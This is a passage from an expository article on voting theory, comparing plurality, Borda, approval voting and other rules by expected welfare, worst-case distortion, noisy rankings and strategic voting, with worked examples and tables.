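(the rule's gain over a random winner) / (the best scoring rule's gain) = *r*.

This holds for any number of candidates. With three,

*r* = (2 − *s* − *w* + 2*sw*) / (2√((1 − *s* + *s*²)(1 − *w* + *w*²))).

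For plurality (*s* = 0) this is (2 − *w*) / (2√(1 − *w* + *w*²)), and for Borda (*s* = 1/2) it is √3 / (2√(1 − *w* + *w*²)). The denominators are the same, so plurality is ahead when 2 − *w* is greater than √3, or

*w* < 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268.

| Best points for a second place (*w*) | Plurality's share of the gain available from rankings | Borda's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 86.6% |
| 1/4 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
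| 0.268 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 1/3 | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| 1/2 | 86.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 86.6% |

The row for *w* = 1/2 agrees with Weber's formulas for uniform utilities. Under those formulas, plurality achieves 75.0 percent of the gain available to someone who knows every utility, and Borda achieves 86.6 percent, so plurality's gain is 86.6 percent of Borda's.

The threshold has a geometric explanation. If we subtract the average from each list of points, all the lists for three candidates lie in one plane, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. Borda lies between plurality and negative plurality, 30 degrees from each. Plurality does better than Borda when the best list is less than halfway from plurality to Borda. Because Borda is in the middle of the range, it always obtains at least 86.6 percent of the available gain, whereas plurality can obtain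 as little as half. This is a good reason to prefer Borda if we know nothing about *w*.

The threshold of 0.268 is an average over elections, and the threshold for a single election can differ. For instance, with Pareto utilities and an exponent of 7, *w* is 0.3, so A, the plurality winner, would have the higher expected total in the nine-voter election. Borda would still do better than plurality over many elections.

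### Utilities that favour plurality

For Pareto utilities, *w* is below the threshold when the exponent is less than 2 + √3, or about 3.73. In these electorates, a few voters have a great deal at stake, and their very large utilities raise the average for first choices much more than the average for second choices.

Plurality's lead in this example disappears if we rescale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1. With an exponent of 3, the average rescaled utility of a second choice is 0.35, well above the threshold, and it stays above 0.28 for every exponent above 1. So in the Pareto case, plurality beats Borda only if voters with very high stakes count for more than the rest. For exponential utilities, rescaling raises *w* from 0.333 to 0.386.

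Not every case is like that. Suppose each voter either likes a candidate, for a utility of 1, or does not, for a utility of 0, and likes any given candidate with probability *p*. Voters break ties at random when they fill in a ranking. The expected utility of a first choice is the chance of liking at least one candidate, that of a second choice is the chance of liking at least two, and that of a last choice is the chance of liking all three. Then

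*w* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) / (3*p*(1 − *p*)) = *p*.

The best value of a second place equals the probability that a voter likes a candidate. If voters like fewer than 27 percent of the candidates, plurality beats Borda. At 20 percent, plurality obtains 98.2 percent of the gain available from rankings, compared with 94.5 percent for Borda. This advantage comes from voters who like at most one candidate and whose lower ranks are mostly arbitrary. It doesn't come from a few voters with extreme utilities, because nobody has more than 1 unit at stake. This seems to me the more realistic way for plurality to beat Borda when voters are sincere.

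### How much welfare rankings can capture

So far we have compared rules with the best one that uses only rankings. A rule that used every voter's utilities could do better. The next table gives social-utility efficiency for three candidates and a large electorate, and the figures all come from the same kind of calculation. We assume that approval voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above their own average for the three.

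| Utilities | Best ranking rule | Plurality | Borda | Approval voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 86.6% | 75.0% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| Exponential | 76.4% | 72.2% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 54.1% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 54.7% |

In the last row, plurality beats Borda by half a percentage point, while even the best ranking rule misses almost half of the possible gain. The choice between the two rules matters much less there than the fact that ballots leave out how much voters care.

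Approval voting comes first in every row, and with three candidates it can never do worse than plurality in this model as long as voters follow the averaging rule. Ballots naming one candidate and ballots naming two have the same spread of points, and each voter who follows the rule casts whichever matches their utilities more closely. Under plurality, everyone has to name one. Low values of *w* can therefore explain why plurality might beat Borda on welfare, but not why it would also beat sincere approval voting.

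*Beyond the worst case* (2023) studies independently drawn utilities and finds that every rule based on rankings can have high distortion on average, meaning that the best candidate's total utility can be many times the winner's. If the distribution stays fixed as the electorate grows, the ratio between any two candidates' totals approaches 1, so losses of that size require utilities that are large but rare relative to the number of voters. When utilities are either 0 or 1, asking each voter a single question about the size of a utility is enough to achieve close to the best possible average distortion.

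Kim (2013) shows that, when nobody can tell the candidates apart in advance, a voting rule can use preference intensities, give voters no reason to lie, and produce more total utility than any rule based on rankings. Kim also finds that, in this setting, essentially every efficient ranking rule gives voters an incentive to report their true rankings. For a family of three-candidate rules, Giles and Postl (2014), in *Equilibrium and effectiveness of two-parameter scoring rules*, find that voters are sincere in every equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy. A voter who doesn't know which candidates are ahead has no reason to desert a favourite. Real voters often do know, so these results support the assumption of sincere voting only within the models.

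### Twenty candidates

Armstrong and Mattei simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. Six of their distributions satisfy the theorem's assumptions, including the uniform, the exponential and the Pareto with exponent 3. The best points often produced much more welfare than standard rules did. No standard rule came close to the best in every setting, and the settings included several definitions of welfare.

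We can also apply the correlation formula to 20 candidates. It assumes a larger electorate than the simulations used, so the figures below are approximations, not simulation results.

| Utilities, 20 candidates | Plurality's share of the gain available from rankings | Borda's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 37.8% | 100% |
| Exponential | 65.8% | 91.0% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 80.8% | 79.3% |

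Plurality's worst case is much worse with 20 candidates than with three. Under Pareto utilities, plurality still does slightly better than Borda, but both now lose about a fifth of the gain that rankings could provide. A rule whose points fall steeply between the top ranks and only slightly between lower ones would do better than either.

Armstrong and Mattei then dropped the theorem's assumptions. They used computer searches to find good points for each rank on 20,000 simulated elections, and tested those points on another 20,000. In one family of electorates, some candidates are better than others and voters tend to agree on which. As the differences in quality grow, every rule they compare except negative plurality is close to the best. This is to be expected, since a candidate whom nearly everyone likes wins under almost any rule.

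In another family, voters and candidates have random positions in a space, and utility falls with distance. The best points have unusual shapes and differ a good deal from the average utilities by rank that the theorem recommends. Yet when the positions are spread evenly over a line, a square or a cube, Borda does almost exactly as well as the best points the search could find. Armstrong and Mattei suggest, but have not proved, that Borda or something very like it may be optimal there. Borda's performance here fits the earlier spatial simulations in which it did well on welfare, and is evidence that its success does not depend on uniform, independent utilities.

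### Other definitions of welfare

Total utility ranks candidates in the same way as average utility, which belongs to a family of measures called power means. A power mean is the *q*-th root of the average of voters' utilities after each has been raised to the power *q*. Setting *q* = 1 gives the ordinary average. As *q* approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare, which penalises inequality. Very negative values of *q* give nearly all the weight to the worst-off voter, and very large positive values give it to the best-off.

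Armstrong and Mattei prove that for each finite *q*, some scoring rule maximises expected welfare in the limit of a large electorate. When *q* is not 0, the points for rank *k* come from the expected value of the utility at that rank raised to the power *q*. When *q* is 0, which gives Nash welfare, they come from the expected logarithm of that utility. Under mild conditions on the distribution, the best points approach plurality's as *q* increases without limit and negative plurality's as *q* decreases without limit.

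With three candidates and uniform utilities, the best value of a second place is *w* = 2/(*q* + 3). This is 2/3 for Nash welfare and 1/2 for total utility, and it drops below 0.268 only when *q* is greater than about 4.5. A *q* that high is an odd standard of welfare, because with *q* = 5, raising one voter's utility from 0.9 to 1 counts for more than raising five voters from 0 to 0.6. Someone who cares about equality has less reason to choose plurality than someone who adds up utilities.

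### Plurality as a lottery

Armstrong and Mattei also prove that plurality is best for every power mean among a different kind of rule, which picks the winner by lottery and gives each candidate a chance proportional to their score. The plurality version is the same as drawing one ballot at random and electing that voter's favourite. In the nine-voter election, A would win with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9.

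Among such lotteries, plurality is best when voters are independent and the distribution treats candidates alike. Points for lower ranks can only move probability from a voter's favourite to candidates that voter likes less, and the other voters gain nothing on average from the shift because their expected utility is the same for every candidate.

This result does not support ordinary plurality. In the even version of the nine-voter election, the lottery's expected total is 48.9, against 55 for ordinary plurality and 60 for Borda. The gap grows with the electorate. With three candidates and uniform utilities, the lottery's expected gain over a random winner is a quarter of a unit however many people vote, because only the voter whose ballot is drawn gains on average. Ordinary plurality's expected gain is about 183 units with a million voters. The lottery's advantage is that it gives nobody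 a reason to vote strategically. In some of the spatial electorates, a lottery that gives points to more than one candidate per ballot does better than the plurality lottery.

### Where the assumptions fail

Both assumptions are unrealistic, and the uneven version of the nine-voter election shows how much this can matter. Its three voters who rank B first value A at 9, while the other six value their second choice at 1. The average for second choices is 33/9, so *w* is about 0.367. Because this is above 1/3, a scoring rule with these points elects B, although A's total utility is 31 units higher. The average is correct, but it does not show that only A is valued highly as a second choice. The distribution of utilities is not symmetric between the candidates, so step 2 of the proof fails.

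Step 3 fails when one voter's ballot contains information about another's utilities. Suppose three candidates stand on a line from 0 to 1, with voters spread evenly along it. The middle candidate's share of first places is half the distance between the outer two. If 5 percent of voters rank the middle candidate first, the outer candidates must be 0.1 apart, and no voter has much at stake. If 40 percent do, the outer candidates are 0.8 apart. The same ranking from the same voter should therefore count differently in the two elections, but a scoring rule gives it the same points. Independence also fails if members of a party share a strong dislike of one opponent, or if a scandal changes many people's opinions at once. Armstrong and Mattei call the assumption of independence "quite misaligned with reality".

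Even where the assumptions hold, choosing the best points requires knowing the distribution of utilities. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) notes that these points are tailored to one distribution, and offers binomial voting as an alternative meant to work across many. With three candidates, binomial voting gives 7, 4 and 1 points, which rescale to 1, 1/2 and 0, the same as Borda.

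Boutilier and colleagues propose learning the points from samples of voters' actual utilities, without assuming independence or equal treatment of the candidates. The number of sample elections needed grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates, but finding the best points for a given sample is computationally hard. In their tests on simulated preferences and one real dataset, the learned rules lost very little welfare on average, and so did several standard rules, including Borda.

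## What each rule guarantees in the worst case

Expected welfare depends on the distribution of utilities, which nobody running a real election knows. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure that does without one. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

(total utility of the best candidate) / (total utility of the rule's winner)

over all elections with a given number of candidates, however many voters there are and whatever utilities lie behind their sincere rankings. A distortion of 4, for example, means that the winner always brings the voters at least a quarter of what the best candidate would have brought. Plurality beats the Borda count on this measure, because plurality's distortion is finite and Borda's is not.

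### A scale for every voter

Without some limit on utilities, one voter with enough at stake could outweigh everybody else and make any rule's distortion infinite. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that rankings provide little information about total utility unless utilities are restricted in some such way.

The usual restriction is that each voter's utilities are at least 0 and sum to 1. Utilities of 10, 1 and 0, for example, become 10/11, 1/11 and 0. Even with this restriction, no rule can avoid some distortion. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half the voters prefer A to B and half prefer B to A. The vote is tied, so suppose the rule elects A. If A's supporters value both candidates at 1/2, and B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0, B's total utility is three times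 A's.

We can do the same worst-case calculation for the nine-voter election, where Borda elects B. That choice does worst when A's four supporters care only about A, C's two care only about C, and B's three value every candidate at 1/3. (A voter who values candidates equally may rank them in any order.) A's total is then 5 and B's is 1, a ratio of 5. Plurality elects A, and the worst utilities for A give B 16/3 and A 4/3, a ratio of 4. So plurality's choice has a slightly better guarantee than Borda's here, although the two versions of this election favour different candidates.

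### Why plurality has a bound

Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, use a short argument to bound plurality's distortion for an election with *m* candidates and *n* voters.

1. The candidates share *n* first places, an average of *n*/*m* each, so the winner has at least *n*/*m*.
2. A voter's *m* utilities sum to 1, so they average 1/*m*, and the favourite's is at least that high.
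3. The winner's total is therefore at least *n*/*m*². No candidate's total can exceed *n*, so the ratio is at most *m*².

That gives 9 for three candidates and 100 for ten. A closer count roughly halves these figures. No rival has more first places than the plurality winner, and a voter who ranks the rival lower than first can value it at no more than 1/2. With these two facts the bound drops to 1 + *m*²/2, which is 5.5 for three candidates and 51 for ten. An election with three equal groups reaches 5.5. One group ranks W first but values everyone equally, the second cares only about V, and the third is split evenly between its favourite, U, and V. If W wins the three-way tie, V's total is 5.5 times W's. (The convention in this literature is that ties go to the worst of the tied candidates.)

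No rule that uses only rankings and no lottery can do much better. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) proves that every such rule has a distortion of at least on the order of *m*². With ten candidates and 80 voters, the construction in the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues gives eight candidates ten first places each. The other two, Y and Z, have none, but each is second on 40 ballots.

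- If the rule elects Y or Z, the voters may care only about their favourites, and the winner's total is 0.
- If the rule elects one of the other eight, call the winner A, and suppose A's supporters rank Y second. They may value all ten candidates at 0.1, which gives A a total of 1 if nobody else values A at all. The 40 voters who rank Z second may value Z at 1/2, so Z's total is 20 from them and 1 from A's supporters.

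The ratio is infinite in one case and 21 in the other. With *m* candidates, the finite ratio is 1 + *m*(*m* − 2)/4, which is about half of plurality's bound when *m* is large.

Lotteries can guarantee lower distortion. Boutilier and colleagues designed one that half the time picks a candidate uniformly at random, and otherwise picks each candidate with probability proportional to their total score, where each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third and so on. Its distortion is at most of the order of √*m* × log *m*, and no lottery based on rankings can guarantee distortion below the order of √*m*.

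### Why the Borda count has none

Three voters rank four candidates:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | X | B | C |
| 2 | B | X | C | A |
| 3 | C | X | A | B |
| Utility | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place, so X wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. X is also the Condorcet winner, beating every rival by 2 to 1. But X's total utility is only 0.06, while A, B and C have 0.98 each. Under plurality those three tie, so whichever is elected has about 16 times the total utility of X.

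We can make the ratio as large as we like by shrinking the lower utilities. With utilities of 0.9997, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0, it is over 1,600. A larger electorate doesn't prevent this, since a million copies of the three voters give the same result.

The problem also arises with only three candidates. Suppose 1,000 voters rank A, X, B, another 1,000 rank B, X, A, and one voter ranks X, A, B. X wins under Borda with 2,002 points to A's 2,001 and B's 2,000, and beats each rival head-to-head by 1,001 votes to 1,000. If the first 2,000 voters care only about their favourites and the last voter values all three candidates equally, A's total utility is 3,001 times X's.

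Any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner fails in the same elections. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that Borda and all Condorcet methods have infinite distortion in this framework. According to Armstrong and Mattei, negative plurality does too.

### How much to read into this

The result compares the rules' guarantees, not their typical performance. In the three-voter election, each voter puts nearly all their utility on one candidate, and for such utilities the points that work best on average are close to plurality's. When second choices are worth something to voters, Borda's winners cannot be nearly this bad. Plurality's guarantee is also so weak that few people would choose the rule for it. With ten candidates, plurality guarantees only 1/51 of the best possible total utility, or about 2 percent.

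Some of the people who work on distortion share this unease. Gölz and colleagues call the distortions unreasonably high and count the recommendation of plurality among the framework's "unnatural prescriptions". *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* replaces the worst case with an expected distortion, averaged over a distribution of utilities. Caragiannis and colleagues tested rules for choosing several winners, and found those designed to limit regret more compelling than those designed to limit distortion. (Regret here is the largest possible difference in welfare, instead of the largest ratio.)

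Distortion depends on what counts as zero utility because it is a ratio of total utilities. In the three-voter election, if every voter got one more unit from every candidate, A's total would be 3.98 and X's 3.06. The ratio would fall from 16 to 1.3, but the voters would still lose 0.92 units by electing X. The utilitarian winner and social-utility efficiency don't depend on where zero is set.

Plurality's bound also depends on the assumption that each voter's utilities sum to 1. Under that assumption, a voter who likes only one candidate gives that candidate a utility of 1, while a voter who likes two equally gives each only 1/2. If each voter's lowest utility is 0 and highest is 1 instead, every first choice is worth 1, so the plurality winner's total is at least *n*/*m* and plurality's distortion is at most *m*. Borda's distortion is still unbounded, because in the three-voter election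 we can raise 0.97 to 1 and shrink the middle utilities as before.

### Approval ballots and random votes

Caragiannis and Procaccia also ask whether voters could reduce distortion by turning their utilities into ballots in some other way. Under plurality, no fixed instruction for how voters with given utilities should vote can bring distortion below the order of *m*², but under approval voting the best one brings it down to the order of *m*.

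Weber's averaging rule is good enough for that. When utilities sum to 1, it tells voters to approve every candidate worth at least 1/*m*. Everyone approves at least one candidate, so the winner has *s* approvals, where *s* is at least *n*/*m*, and a total utility of at least *s*/*m*. A rival has at most *s* approvals, worth at most 1 each, and gets less than 1/*m* from every other voter. The ratio is then at most

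(*s* + (*n* − *s*)/*m*) / (*s*/*m*) = *m* − 1 + *n*/*s* ≤ 2*m* − 1.

This is 5 for three candidates and 19 for ten, compared with 5.5 and 51 for plurality. The guarantee doesn't hold if voters approve two of three candidates regardless of utility, because they are then using negative plurality.

Random votes can bring plurality's distortion down almost to 1. Suppose each voter names a candidate with a probability equal to the voter's utility for that candidate. Each candidate's expected vote then equals their total utility. In the uneven version of the nine-voter election, with each voter's utilities rescaled to sum to 1, the expected votes are 5.06 for A, 2.12 for B and 1.82 for C. In the even version they are 3.67, 4 and 1.33. Voters rank the candidates the same way in both versions, yet the utilitarian winner leads in each. With nine voters, chance would often upset the result, but for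 three candidates and a million voters, Caragiannis and Procaccia's formula limits the distortion to about 1.03. They had in mind teams of cooperating machines, such as rovers on Mars, which would follow the instruction to vote this way. Human voters have no obvious reason to randomize their votes for the electorate's benefit, but the example shows that plurality ballots can carry information about the intensity of preferences if people do not always vote for their favourite.

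### Distances instead of utilities

Metric distortion treats voters and candidates as points in a space, as the spatial models do. A voter's disutility is the distance to the winner, and the distortion is the largest possible ratio between the winner's total distance from the voters and the smallest total distance of any candidate. Each voter's utilities don't need to sum to 1. The triangle inequality limits the distortion, because going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

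It rules out anything like the disaster of the three-voter election. Voters 2 and 3 rank X above A, so X is no further from them than A is. Voter 1 may be far from X, but the route from voter 1 to A, on to voter 2 and then to X gives

*d*(1, X) ≤ *d*(1, A) + *d*(2, A) + *d*(2, X) ≤ *d*(1, A) + 2*d*(2, A).

The same holds with voter 3 in place of voter 2. Averaging the two inequalities shows that voter 1's distance from X is at most A's total distance. X's total is therefore at most twice A's, and by symmetry at most twice B's or C's.

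Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, list the bounds for common rules:

| Rule | Metric distortion | With 3 candidates | With 10 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 2*m* − 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Borda | 2*m* − 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Copeland's rule | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Plurality no longer has an advantage over Borda, and a Condorcet method is far ahead of both in a crowded field.

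Vote-splitting explains plurality's figure. Suppose nine of ten candidates are at almost the same point, along with nine tenths of the voters, who divide their votes equally among the nine. The tenth candidate, W, is one unit away, and the remaining tenth of the voters are halfway between and vote for W. Each candidate then has a tenth of the votes. If W wins the tie, the average distance from the voters to the winner is 0.95, compared with 0.05 for any of the other nine, a ratio of 19.

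The lowest possible metric distortion for a rule without a lottery is 3, and *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) presents a rule that achieves it. But *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) proves that the same rule's distortion grows with the number of voters when each voter's utilities sum to 1. Approval voting also ranks differently in the two frameworks, since its metric distortion is unbounded.

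The metric framework also has to assume that political preferences behave like distances. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one voter likes both X and Y a great deal and another likes X, the triangle inequality implies that the second voter must like Y as well. Many real voters don't fit this pattern.

### When rankings are noisy

Borda's infinite distortion depends on voters who rank X above their third choice every time, for the sake of a hundredth of a unit. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Hamidreza Alipour and Mohak Goyal (February 2026) assume that voters make mistakes, and that they make more of them when little is at stake. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each voter perceives every candidate's utility with a random error and ranks the candidates accordingly. If a voter values one candidate *t* units more than another, the probability of ranking them in the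 right order is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βt*)).

The parameter *β* measures how accurate the rankings are, so a higher *β* means less noise. At *β* = 5, a voter ranks two candidates in the right order 99 percent of the time if they differ by 1 unit, 62 percent if they differ by 0.1, and 51 percent if they differ by 0.01. In a large electorate, weak preferences almost cancel out but strong ones do not, so the vote totals now contain information about intensity.

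Suppose the electorate consists of many copies of the three-voter election, still at *β* = 5. Type 1 voters prefer A to X by 0.95 units and nearly always rank A higher. Types 2 and 3 prefer X to A by only 0.02 and 0.01 units, and rank X higher 52 and 51 percent of the time. X gets 35 percent of the vote against A, and the same against B and C. X, formerly the Condorcet winner, is now the Condorcet loser and comes last under Borda. X wins again only if *β* is above about 76.

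Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion of Borda and of Copeland's rule is then at most

*β*(1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*)),

however many candidates there are. This is barely more than *β* itself once *β* reaches 5.

The proof starts with two candidates, using an inequality from Gölz and colleagues. Near zero, the curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability has a slope of *β*/4, and it is nowhere steeper. For positive differences up to 1, the curve rises above 1/2 by at least *c* for each unit of difference, where *c* is its height above 1/2 at a difference of 1. It follows that

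(X's vote share against Z) − 1/2 ≤ (*β*/4) × (X's average utility) − *c* × (Z's average utility).

If X wins, the left side is not negative, so Z's utility is at most *β*/(4*c*) times X's. This is half the bound above, or about 2.5 when *β* is 5.

A Copeland winner beats either the best candidate or someone who beats the best candidate. Applying the two-candidate result twice would give the square of *β*/(4*c*), and Alipour and Goyal show that doubling it is enough. For Borda, they use the fact that the winner's score is above average and at least as high as the best candidate's. If the other candidates are worth, on average, at least half as much as the best one, only a reasonably good candidate can score above average. If they are worth less, the best candidate beats them by wide margins, which the winner must match.

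Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved the squared bound for Borda and showed that its distortion can get close to *β* when *β* is large. They also found that distortion of about *β*/2 is unavoidable for any rule that elects a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/*m*. The problem is that the curve flattens as preferences get stronger. At *β* = 5, a preference of 1 unit moves the expected vote only about twice as far as a preference of 0.2 units, so a small minority with a great deal at stake still counts for too little.

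| *β* | Unavoidable distortion | Borda and Copeland, at most | Earlier limit for Borda | Plurality with 100 candidates, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 | about 49 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | about 49 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | about 49 |

According to Alipour and Goyal, plurality's distortion is at least about half the smaller of *m* and *e*^*β*, minus 1. Their example again relies on vote-splitting. With ten candidates and *β* = 5, suppose 10.6 percent of voters value only W, at 1, and the rest value each of the other nine at 1 and W at 0. W wins with 10.1 percent of the votes to 10.0 percent for each of the others. Any of those nine would bring 8.4 times as much utility as W, which is more than Borda's limit of 5.1. The same construction exceeds Borda's limit with seven candidates but not with six, so these bounds do not show which rule is safer in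 the three-candidate elections that most of the simulations use.

The example depends as much on the scale of the utilities as on the noise. Most of its voters have utilities that total nine, while those of W's supporters total one. If every voter's utilities had to sum to 1, W would average 0.106 per voter and each of the nine other candidates 0.099, so W would be the utilitarian winner. Alipour and Goyal's upper bounds for Borda and Copeland also hold when utilities sum to 1, but their lower bound for plurality does not carry over in the same way. Noise does clearly improve Borda's worst case.

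Noise also lowers distortion in the metric framework, where Goyal and Sarmasarkar let the odds that a voter ranks the closer of two candidates higher depend on the ratio of their distances from the voter. If those odds are 4 to 1 when one candidate is twice as close as the other, Copeland's distortion falls from 5 to at most 2 in large elections, and Borda's no longer grows with the number of candidates. Plurality's distortion still grows, but with ten candidates it falls from 19 to about 11.

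A rule can guarantee more when voters make more mistakes because the model assumes that errors depend on intensity of preference in a known way and are independent between voters. They would not be independent if one misleading campaign fooled thousands. Another weakness, which Alipour and Goyal acknowledge, is that voters in their model respond to differences in utility, while distortion measures a ratio. If two candidates are worth 0.01 and 0.001 to every voter, the first is ten times as good, but at *β* = 5 the second still gets almost 49 percent of the vote.

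## How strategic votes can carry preference intensity

Strategic voting, like random mistakes, can let preference intensity affect an election result. Under plurality, a voter whose favourite has little chance of winning can vote for that candidate anyway or switch to their second choice. Switching is more attractive the more they prefer their second choice to their last, so the number of voters who switch depends on how strong their preferences are.

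The nine-voter election now has new utilities for middle choices, while favourites are still worth 10 and last choices 0. The four voters who rank A, B, C value B at 1, the three who rank B, A, C value A at 1, and the two who rank C, B, A value B at *g*. The totals are 43 for A, 34 + 2*g* for B and 20 for C, so B is the utilitarian winner when *g* is above 4.5. Under plurality, A wins if everyone votes sincerely, but B wins by 5 to 4 if both of C's supporters switch to B.

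| Value of B to C's supporters (*g*) | A's total | B's total | Change in total utility if both switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43 | 36 | −7 |
| 4.5 | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| 8 | 43 | 50 | +7 |

Both of C's supporters gain from the switch whenever *g* is above 0, but the nine voters as a group gain only above 4.5.

Whether C's supporters switch to B depends on which ties they think are likely. Suppose they believe that a near tie has a 0.7 chance of being between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. A vote for C then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − *g*), and a vote for B has an expected value of 0.7 × *g* − 0.1 × (10 − *g*). Voting for B is better when *g* is above 4.44, which is almost exactly where switching starts to help the group.

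That is a coincidence of the chosen probabilities. If C's supporters are certain that C cannot win, they switch for any *g* above 0, and at *g* = 1 the group loses 7 units because they switch. If they put the three chances at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, they switch only when *g* is above 9.4, and at *g* = 8 the group loses 7 units because they don't switch. So strategic votes convey intensity only if voters are unsure enough for intensity to affect their choice.

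In a larger electorate, the number of C's supporters who switch to B also matters. Suppose each of the nine voters is replaced by a thousand, and the chances stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the values that C's supporters place on B are spread evenly from 0 to 10, then 1,111 of the 2,000 switch, and B wins by 4,111 to 4,000. B also has the higher total utility, by 44,000 to 43,000. If the values run only from 0 to 8, then 889 switch and A wins by 4,000 to 3,889, so plurality again elects the candidate with the higher total utility, this time by 43,000 to 42,000.

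Lehtinen calls the general pattern counterbalancing. Every candidate may gain some strategic votes and lose others, but a broadly liked candidate tends to gain more than they lose.

### Lehtinen's model

The 2008 simulations by Lehtinen have three candidates, here called X, Y and Z, and 2,001 voters. Each election has five steps.

1. Every voter draws a utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate, with all values equally likely.
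2. A parameter, written *c* here, links intensity to ranking. Each voter's middle utility is first expressed as a fraction of the distance from their worst candidate to their best. For voters who rank Y second, the computer multiplies this fraction by *c*. For voters who rank X second, it replaces the fraction with 1 minus *c* times the fraction.
3. Each voter receives a noisy signal of how much sincere support each candidate has.
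4. From these signals, the voter estimates the relative chances of a tie between each pair of candidates.
5. The voter casts the ballot with the highest expected utility. Under approval voting, this means approving every candidate for whom a vote has a positive expected value.

Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each setting and compared the winners with those under sincere voting.

At *c* = 1, intensity is unrelated to ranking. The link is strongest at *c* = 0.5, where voters who rank X second place X, on average, 75 percent of the way from their worst candidate to their best. The corresponding figure is 50 percent for voters who rank Z second and 25 percent for those who rank Y second. These differences don't change any voter's ranking. X's total utility is on average about 83 units above Z's, and the difference typically varies by only about 18 units by chance, so X is practically always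 the utilitarian winner.

Lehtinen calls the model impartial anonymous culture, but the voters draw their utilities independently, so it is impartial culture as defined earlier. The three candidates therefore receive nearly equal numbers of first-place rankings, and a small number of strategic votes can decide the election. Lehtinen acknowledges that the simulated elections are closer than most real ones.

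The noise in the signals ranges from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. At about 1.05 points, it varies as much as the candidates' shares of first places do. To estimate the chance of a tie, a voter draws a bell curve around each predicted share and measures how much the curves overlap. The formula simplifies to

2Φ(−*d* / 2*σ*),

where *d* is the predicted gap between the leader and the weaker candidate in the pair, *σ* is the width of the bell curves, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A smaller *σ* means a more confident voter.

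Suppose a voter predicts shares of 34.5, 33.5 and 32 percent, with *σ* at 0.9 points. The formula gives 0.58 for a tie between the top two candidates and 0.16 for each tie involving the third. Under plurality, a supporter of the third candidate switches to their second choice if they rate it more than 54 percent of the way from their worst candidate to their best. Under approval voting, the same voter also approves their second choice if they rate it above 22 percent on that scale. Supporters of the two leading candidates never switch under plurality in this model.

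Our example has 1,800 voters, 300 with each ranking, at *c* = 0.5. We assume that they all perceive gaps of that size but may disagree about who is last.

| Candidate | Sincere votes | Strategic votes if a third of voters expect each candidate to be last | Strategic votes if everyone expects X to be last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 600 | 737 | 463 |
| Y | 600 | 463 | 600 |
| Z | 600 | 600 | 737 |

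When opinions are divided, X gains 182 votes and loses 46. Y gains none, because nobody who ranks Y second likes Y enough to switch. But if everyone expects X to finish last, only X's own supporters consider switching, so X loses votes and gains none. Strategic voting under plurality can therefore eliminate the most widely liked candidate if polls show that candidate in last place.

### Results for plurality and approval voting

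How well do the rules do before anyone votes strategically? For a large electorate at *c* = 1, we can calculate utilitarian efficiency from the correlation *r* between a candidate's score and total utility. With three candidates, it is

1/3 + 3(arcsin *r* + arcsin(*r*/2)) / 4π + 3(arcsin² *r* − arcsin²(*r*/2)) / 4π².

The correlation is 0.750 for plurality, 0.866 for Borda and 0.875 for approval voting, the same figures as in Weber's results for uniform utilities.

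| Utilitarian efficiency, sincere voters | Plurality | Borda | Approval voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No link between intensity and ranking (*c* = 1) | 67% | 76% | 77% |
| Strongest link (*c* = 0.5) | 33% | 33% | nearly 100% |

In the second row, plurality and Borda do no better than picking a winner at random, because the rankings favour all three candidates equally. X is nearly always the best candidate, but only because of preference intensities. Approval voting does well because everyone who ranks X second rates X above the midpoint of their scale and so approves X. Lehtinen (2010), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, also reports that sincere plurality elects X in only a third of elections when the link is strong.

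According to the review by Ianovski and colleagues, strategic voting raises plurality's utilitarian efficiency in Lehtinen's simulations from about 35 percent to as much as 95 percent. The effect is smaller when the link between intensity and ranking is weaker. Under approval voting, strategic and sincere voters produce very similar results.

The rise from 35 to 95 percent is impressive, but it starts from a case where sincere plurality ballots contain no information about who is best. In an electorate where sincere plurality already elects the utilitarian winner nine times out of ten, as in the German survey data, the gain can be at most 10 points.

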